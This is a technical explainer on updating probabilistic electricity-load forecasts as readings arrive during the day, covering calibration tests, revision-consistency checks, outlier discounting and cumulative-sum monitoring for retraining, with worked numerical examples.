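| Readings used | Period forecast | Typical error, unrevised | Typical error, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Noon | 2 | 1.65 |
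| Morning | Evening | 2 | 2.26 |
| Morning and noon | Evening | 2 | 1.65 |

Revising the forecast after the morning reading lowers the squared error at noon but raises it by 28% in the evening. The mean squared error averaged over both times still falls slightly, from 4 to 3.92, so the average alone doesn't show the evening increase.

Bölat and colleagues calculate the error for every combination of update time and target hour. A forecaster can use the resulting triangular map of the day for diagnosis. If losses appear only where the update time and target hour are far apart, the long-range correlations are probably too strong. Losses at one target hour, whatever the update time, suggest that something has changed at that hour. Losses that begin with one reading suggest a bias or a meter problem at that time.

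The simulated days also help to separate faults in the update from faults in the day-ahead model. A poor result on those days must come from the approximation with a limited number of components. A gain that shrinks on real days, as it did for solar output, suggests a fault in the day-ahead model.

### PIT values one step ahead

Each reading tests the latest forecast made before it arrived. In the example, the morning reading of 13 has a PIT value of 0.933. The noon reading of 14 has a PIT value of 0.37 under the revised noon forecast, 14.4 ± 1.2. If the evening load is 13, its PIT value under the latest evening forecast, 12.6 ± 1.2, is 0.63.

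Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, review what these values should look like. If each forecast is the correct distribution given all earlier forecasts and readings, the PIT values are uniform and independent of each other. Standard tests such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov, which measures the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative frequencies, then apply directly. If each forecast is only calibrated on its own, the PIT values are uniform but may be dependent, as those from a day-ahead forecast usually are across hours because its errors persist.

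The product of the one-step densities is the joint density of the day, so this test covers the whole joint distribution. It can detect faults that scores may not reveal. For example, if the stated hourly correlation is 0.95 and the true one is 0.85, the forecast one hour ahead is far more accurate than the unrevised one, but its 90% interval contains only 66% of outcomes.

The pattern of the PIT values also helps to identify the cause. If the forecaster assumes a correlation of 0.8 when the true correlation is 0.3, 36% of the noon values lie below 0.05 or above 0.95, instead of 10%. The morning and noon values, converted to normal scores, then have a correlation of −0.46, because a high morning raises the noon forecast too much. A lasting bias of 2 gigawatts instead shifts the average PIT value from 0.5 to 0.76 for the morning and 0.59 for noon.

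### Revisions that earlier revisions predict

Successive forecasts for the same hour provide another check. If earlier revisions predict the next one, the current forecast should already include that change. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) therefore tested whether revisions were uncorrelated with earlier ones. Across macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts, 50 of 51 correlations were positive, which meant that forecasters had moved in the right direction but by too little at a time.

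Wilkinson and Ferro describe an artificial forecaster who behaves this way, issuing the average of its previous forecast and the best current one. In the running example, the best evening forecast goes from 11 to 12.92 and then to 12.6, so this forecaster would issue 11, 11.96 and 12.28. On average, each revision is half as large as the one before it and in the same direction, though the new reading also affects it.

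When the assumed correlations are too strong, successive revisions tend to have opposite signs. If the forecaster assumes a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring periods and the true value is 0.3, the noon update removes, on average, 62% of what the morning update added to the evening forecast. Users see a forecast that repeatedly jumps and then moves back.

The same test works for probabilities of an event. The chance of an evening load above 13 is 16% in the original forecast, 48% after the morning reading and 37% after the noon reading. Regnier's *Efficient probability sequences* (2014) proves that the revisions in such a sequence should have an expected value of zero and be uncorrelated, provided that nobody can improve the latest probability by using only the earlier ones.

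A single sequence of forecasts can't show whether a forecasting system meets this requirement. In October 2012, the US National Hurricane Center forecast whether strong winds from Hurricane Sandy would reach New York City on 29 October. Its daily probabilities were 14%, 31%, 42%, 80% and 92%, and the winds came. Every revision was upwards, but that would sometimes happen even with perfect forecasts. Testing the requirement takes many storms, including those that turned away.

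### Testing revisions of a whole distribution

Testing means or single probabilities leaves the rest of the distribution unchecked. Measuring the distance between successive distributions doesn't solve this, because a distance is never negative and so averages zero only if the forecast never changes. Wilkinson and Ferro instead draw a random value from the newer forecast and find its PIT value under the older one, which they call a synthetic PIT value.

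Suppose the forecaster revises the evening forecast from 11 ± 2 to 12.92 ± 1.54 after the morning reading, and a random draw from the revised forecast is 13.5. The draw's PIT value under the original forecast is 0.89. After the noon reading, the forecaster draws a value from the new forecast and finds its PIT value under the previous one. The last PIT value uses the real outcome and the final forecast. If the forecasts are consistent, all these PIT values are uniform and independent.

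In one of the artificial examples, a forecaster believes that the shocks have a variance of 4 when it is really 1. The forecaster revises the mean correctly, and the revisions are unpredictable, so Nordhaus's test does not detect the error. Each shock lowers the stated variance by 4 but moves the mean by much less than that drop implies. The synthetic PIT values therefore cluster around 0.5.

A forecaster who ignores every reading and repeats a calibrated day-ahead forecast passes all of these tests. The revisions are zero, so nothing can predict them. Consistency tests therefore need to be used with scores such as CRPS, which show whether the forecaster used the readings well.

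### Comparing movement with the stated reduction in variance

A forecast that moves a lot should also become much more certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, prove that for anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, the average squared movement of the mean equals the average reduction in variance. The noon forecast in the example passes this check because its average squared movement of 2.56 equals the fall in variance from 4 to 1.44.

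The next table shows this check for the evening forecast. The last column assumes true correlations of 0.3 between neighbouring periods and 0.09 between morning and evening.

| Step | Stated reduction in variance | Average squared movement if the forecast is right | Average squared movement if the true correlations are lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning reading | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Noon reading | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.97 |
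| Evening outcome | 1.44 | 1.44 | 4.64 |
| Total | 4.00 | 4.00 | 9.25 |

The morning surprise is the expected size even when the correlations are wrong, so the morning step shows no fault. The fault appears only when the next reading is inconsistent with the revised forecast. Detecting it therefore takes at least two updates, or one update and the outcome.

The test also needs many days. On a day with a morning surprise of 3, the squared movement of the noon mean is 5.76, more than twice the average, even though nothing is wrong with the forecast. Augenblick and Rabin average the difference between movement and reduction and divide it by its standard error. For the noon step in the table, the excess reaches two standard errors after about 17 days. An excess of 20% in the morning step would take almost 300 days to reach that level.

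They applied the test to probabilities that people and algorithms had revised over time:

- More than three thousand forecasters of geopolitical events moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified.
- An algorithm that updated the chance of winning during baseball games moved slightly too little.
- Prices in a large betting market came close to equality, once Augenblick and Rabin had removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

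Even a well-designed algorithm can therefore fail the test.

Random noise in the issued forecast also creates excess movement. If a forecaster calculates the mean from new random trajectories at every update, the sampling error adds about twice its variance to each squared movement. Reusing the same random numbers, or simulating many more trajectories, reduces this effect.

Augenblick and Rabin prove that without the stated variance, any sequence of point forecasts, however erratic, could come from correct updating. A forecaster who issues only point forecasts can still check whether the revisions are correlated.

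### What each repair addresses

| Repair | What it helps with | What it doesn't help with |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking long-range correlations | Gains that are too large for distant hours | Lasting bias, news, faulty readings |
| Discounting the likelihood | Faulty readings, and many readings that repeat the same information | Lasting bias, news |
| Blending with the unrevised forecast | Revisions that go wrong far ahead | Lasting bias, which blending partly restores |
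| Monitoring errors, then correcting the bias or retraining | Lasting bias, and changed relations between inputs and load | A single unusual day, a single bad reading |

Shrinking, discounting and blending all make revisions smaller, but they produce different forecast uncertainties. For the earlier forecaster who uses a correlation of 0.8 when the true value is 0.3, each method can reduce the gain from morning to noon to the correct 0.3, which lowers the typical error to 1.91.

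| Method | Setting that gives a gain of 0.3 | Stated standard deviation | Outcomes inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair (gain 0.8) | None | 1.2 | 64% |
| Shrink the correlation | 0.3 in place of 0.8 | 1.91 | 90% |
| Discount the likelihood | Reading error variance of 6.67 | 1.74 | 87% |
| Blend each trajectory with its unrevised version | 62.5% of the unrevised one | 1.56 | 82% |

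Shrinking the correlation repairs both the mean and the spread because the error comes from a correlation that is too high. Discounting and blending leave that correlation in the model, so the model still overestimates how much of the noon load the morning explains. A forecaster who uses them should check the interval coverage afterwards and widen the intervals if coverage is too low.

### Shrinking and blending in practice

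In the case with true correlations of 0.6 and 0.1, localisation factors of 0.75 for neighbouring periods and 0.15 for morning and evening would shrink the correlations from 0.8 and 0.64 to 0.6 and 0.096. The typical evening error after the morning reading then falls from 2.26 to 1.99, slightly better than with no revision. The forecaster can choose the factors by scoring past days, one pair of hours at a time. But the factors must form a valid correlation matrix, or the shrunken matrix may imply negative variances.

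The best evidence for blending comes from the 40-variable weather system, where it kept Kawasaki and colleagues' repeatedly updated forecasts from becoming worse than the unrevised ones at long horizons. They suspect that their related method for the spread also helps, by gradually reducing the influence of old updates relative to the newest observations. They also suggest adapting the settings to each update time, which a load forecaster could do by tuning one blending weight for each update time and horizon.

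Too much blending with the old forecast makes the revised forecast adjust too slowly. If successive revisions are clearly positively correlated, the old forecast has too much weight. Blending with a newly issued forecast, unlike blending with the old one, also brings in the latest weather information.

### Discounting suspicious readings

The ordinary update multiplies the forecast density by the likelihood, the density of the reading for each possible true load. *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (2024) multiplies the log-likelihood by a weight W² that depends on how far the reading is from its forecast:

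new density ∝ (likelihood of the reading)^(W²) × old density

For a Gaussian reading error with variance R, this is the same as replacing R with R/W². The update still has a Gaussian formula and takes the same amount of computation. The paper gives versions for the standard Kalman filter, a nonlinear extension and ensembles.

A simple choice is W² = 1 / (1 + (surprise / c)²), where c sets how large a surprise must be before the forecaster starts to doubt it. The table uses R = 1 and c = 3.

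| Morning surprise | Shift in the noon forecast, ordinary | Shift, discounted | Noon standard deviation, ordinary | Standard deviation, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 6.40 | 1.99 | 1.40 | 1.83 |
| 30 | 19.20 | 0.91 | 1.40 | 1.98 |

With these settings, no single reading can move the noon forecast by more than about 2.1 gigawatts. After an absurd reading, the forecast is almost the same as the unrevised one, with a standard deviation close to 2.

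The discount applies equally to a true reading on an extraordinary day. If the morning load really is 20, the forecaster should move the noon forecast a long way, but the discounted update moves it by only 2. *A Robust State Filter Against Unmodeled Process And Measurement Noise* (2025) makes the same criticism, that giving outlying readings less weight also slows the filter's response to a real change. Reimann and Reich (2026), in *Robust Ensemble Kalman Filtering Under Observation Noise Misspecification*, discount readings differently but also keep the Gaussian formulas. Their simulations of target tracking and of two chaotic systems show a similar conflict between robustness to bad readings and stability of the filter.

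A forecaster can't tell from one unusual reading whether the meter is faulty or the load has really changed, but can usually tell by checking a second meter on the same load. Without a second meter, the forecaster can wait for the next reading, since a brief fault disappears while a real change tends to last. Waiting doesn't help if the meter is stuck, because that fault lasts too.

A fixed discount also suits readings that repeat the same information, such as the five-minute readings that increased the logarithm of the ratio between two mixture weights to 18 by noon. If those readings contain no more information than hourly ones, raising the likelihood to the power 1/12 reduces the logarithm to 1.5 and the weight of the better component to 0.82.

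### When to retrain

A monitor for lasting bias can add up small errors until they become convincing. A common scheme, the cumulative sum, divides each day's error by its standard deviation to get z, and updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + z − 0.5)

A second total does the same with −z, to catch forecasts that are too high. An alarm sounds when either total exceeds 5. If the forecast is right and its errors on different days are independent, a false alarm occurs about once in 470 days. A bias of one standard deviation, such as the 2 gigawatts from the new data centre, triggers the alarm after about 10 days on average. Spells of unusual weather make errors persist from day to day, so false alarms are more frequent than this and the threshold may need to be higher.

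The monitor should use the errors of the original day-ahead forecast, because conditioning hides much of a lasting bias. At noon, only 0.4 gigawatts of the bias remains after conditioning, a third of the stated standard deviation. With the conditioned noon errors, the same monitor would take about 86 days to detect the data centre.

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not which repair is needed. If all hours have shifted by a similar amount, a bias correction is enough. If the errors depend on the weather, as they would after new solar panels are installed, the relation between inputs and load has changed and retraining is the better choice. If the average error is still zero but the one-step PIT values are no longer uniform, the forecaster may only need to re-estimate the covariance matrix.

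*Sequential Methods for Error Correction of Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasts* (2025) corrects the output of neural networks with a quantile regression that adapts as new readings arrive, every five minutes in actual use, and concludes that the networks therefore need less frequent retraining. However, the corrections often disrupt the dependence between hours in the original ensembles, and the study leaves restoring it to future work. A forecast with well-corrected hourly distributions can therefore still have the wrong gains for conditioning.

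Retraining changes the gains as well. The new model makes different errors, so a covariance matrix from the old model's archive no longer applies. Before conditioning the new forecasts, the forecaster has to estimate a new matrix from the new model's errors on past days that it didn't see in training.
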